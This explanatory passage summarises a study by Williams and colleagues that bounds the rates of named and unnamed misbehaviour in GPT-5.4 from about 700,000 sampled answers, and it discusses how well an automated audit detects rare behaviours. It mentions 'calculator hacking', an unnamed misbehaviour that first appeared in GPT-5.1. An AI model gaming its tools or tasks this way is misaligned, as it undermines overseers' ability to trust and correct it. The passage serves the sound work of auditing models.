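Williams and colleagues' study shows how much harder it is to rule out unnamed behavior. Their sample for GPT-5.4 had about 700,000 answers. If a named behavior never appeared in it, the upper limit on its rate would be about four in a million. For each new, unnamed type of misbehavior, their limit was 29 in a million, about seven times higher. They assumed that there were at most ten such types and that their automated audit would find any that appeared at least ten times. A type with a rate of 29 in a million should appear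 20 times on average and has only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The chance of missing at least one of ten such types is therefore at most 5%.

Calculator hacking was once an unnamed behavior of this kind. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and a forecast limited to known failures would have missed it. Williams and colleagues found in retrospect that their audit would have caught it before release. But calculator hacking was fairly common, so this result is little evidence that the audit would find much rarer behaviors.
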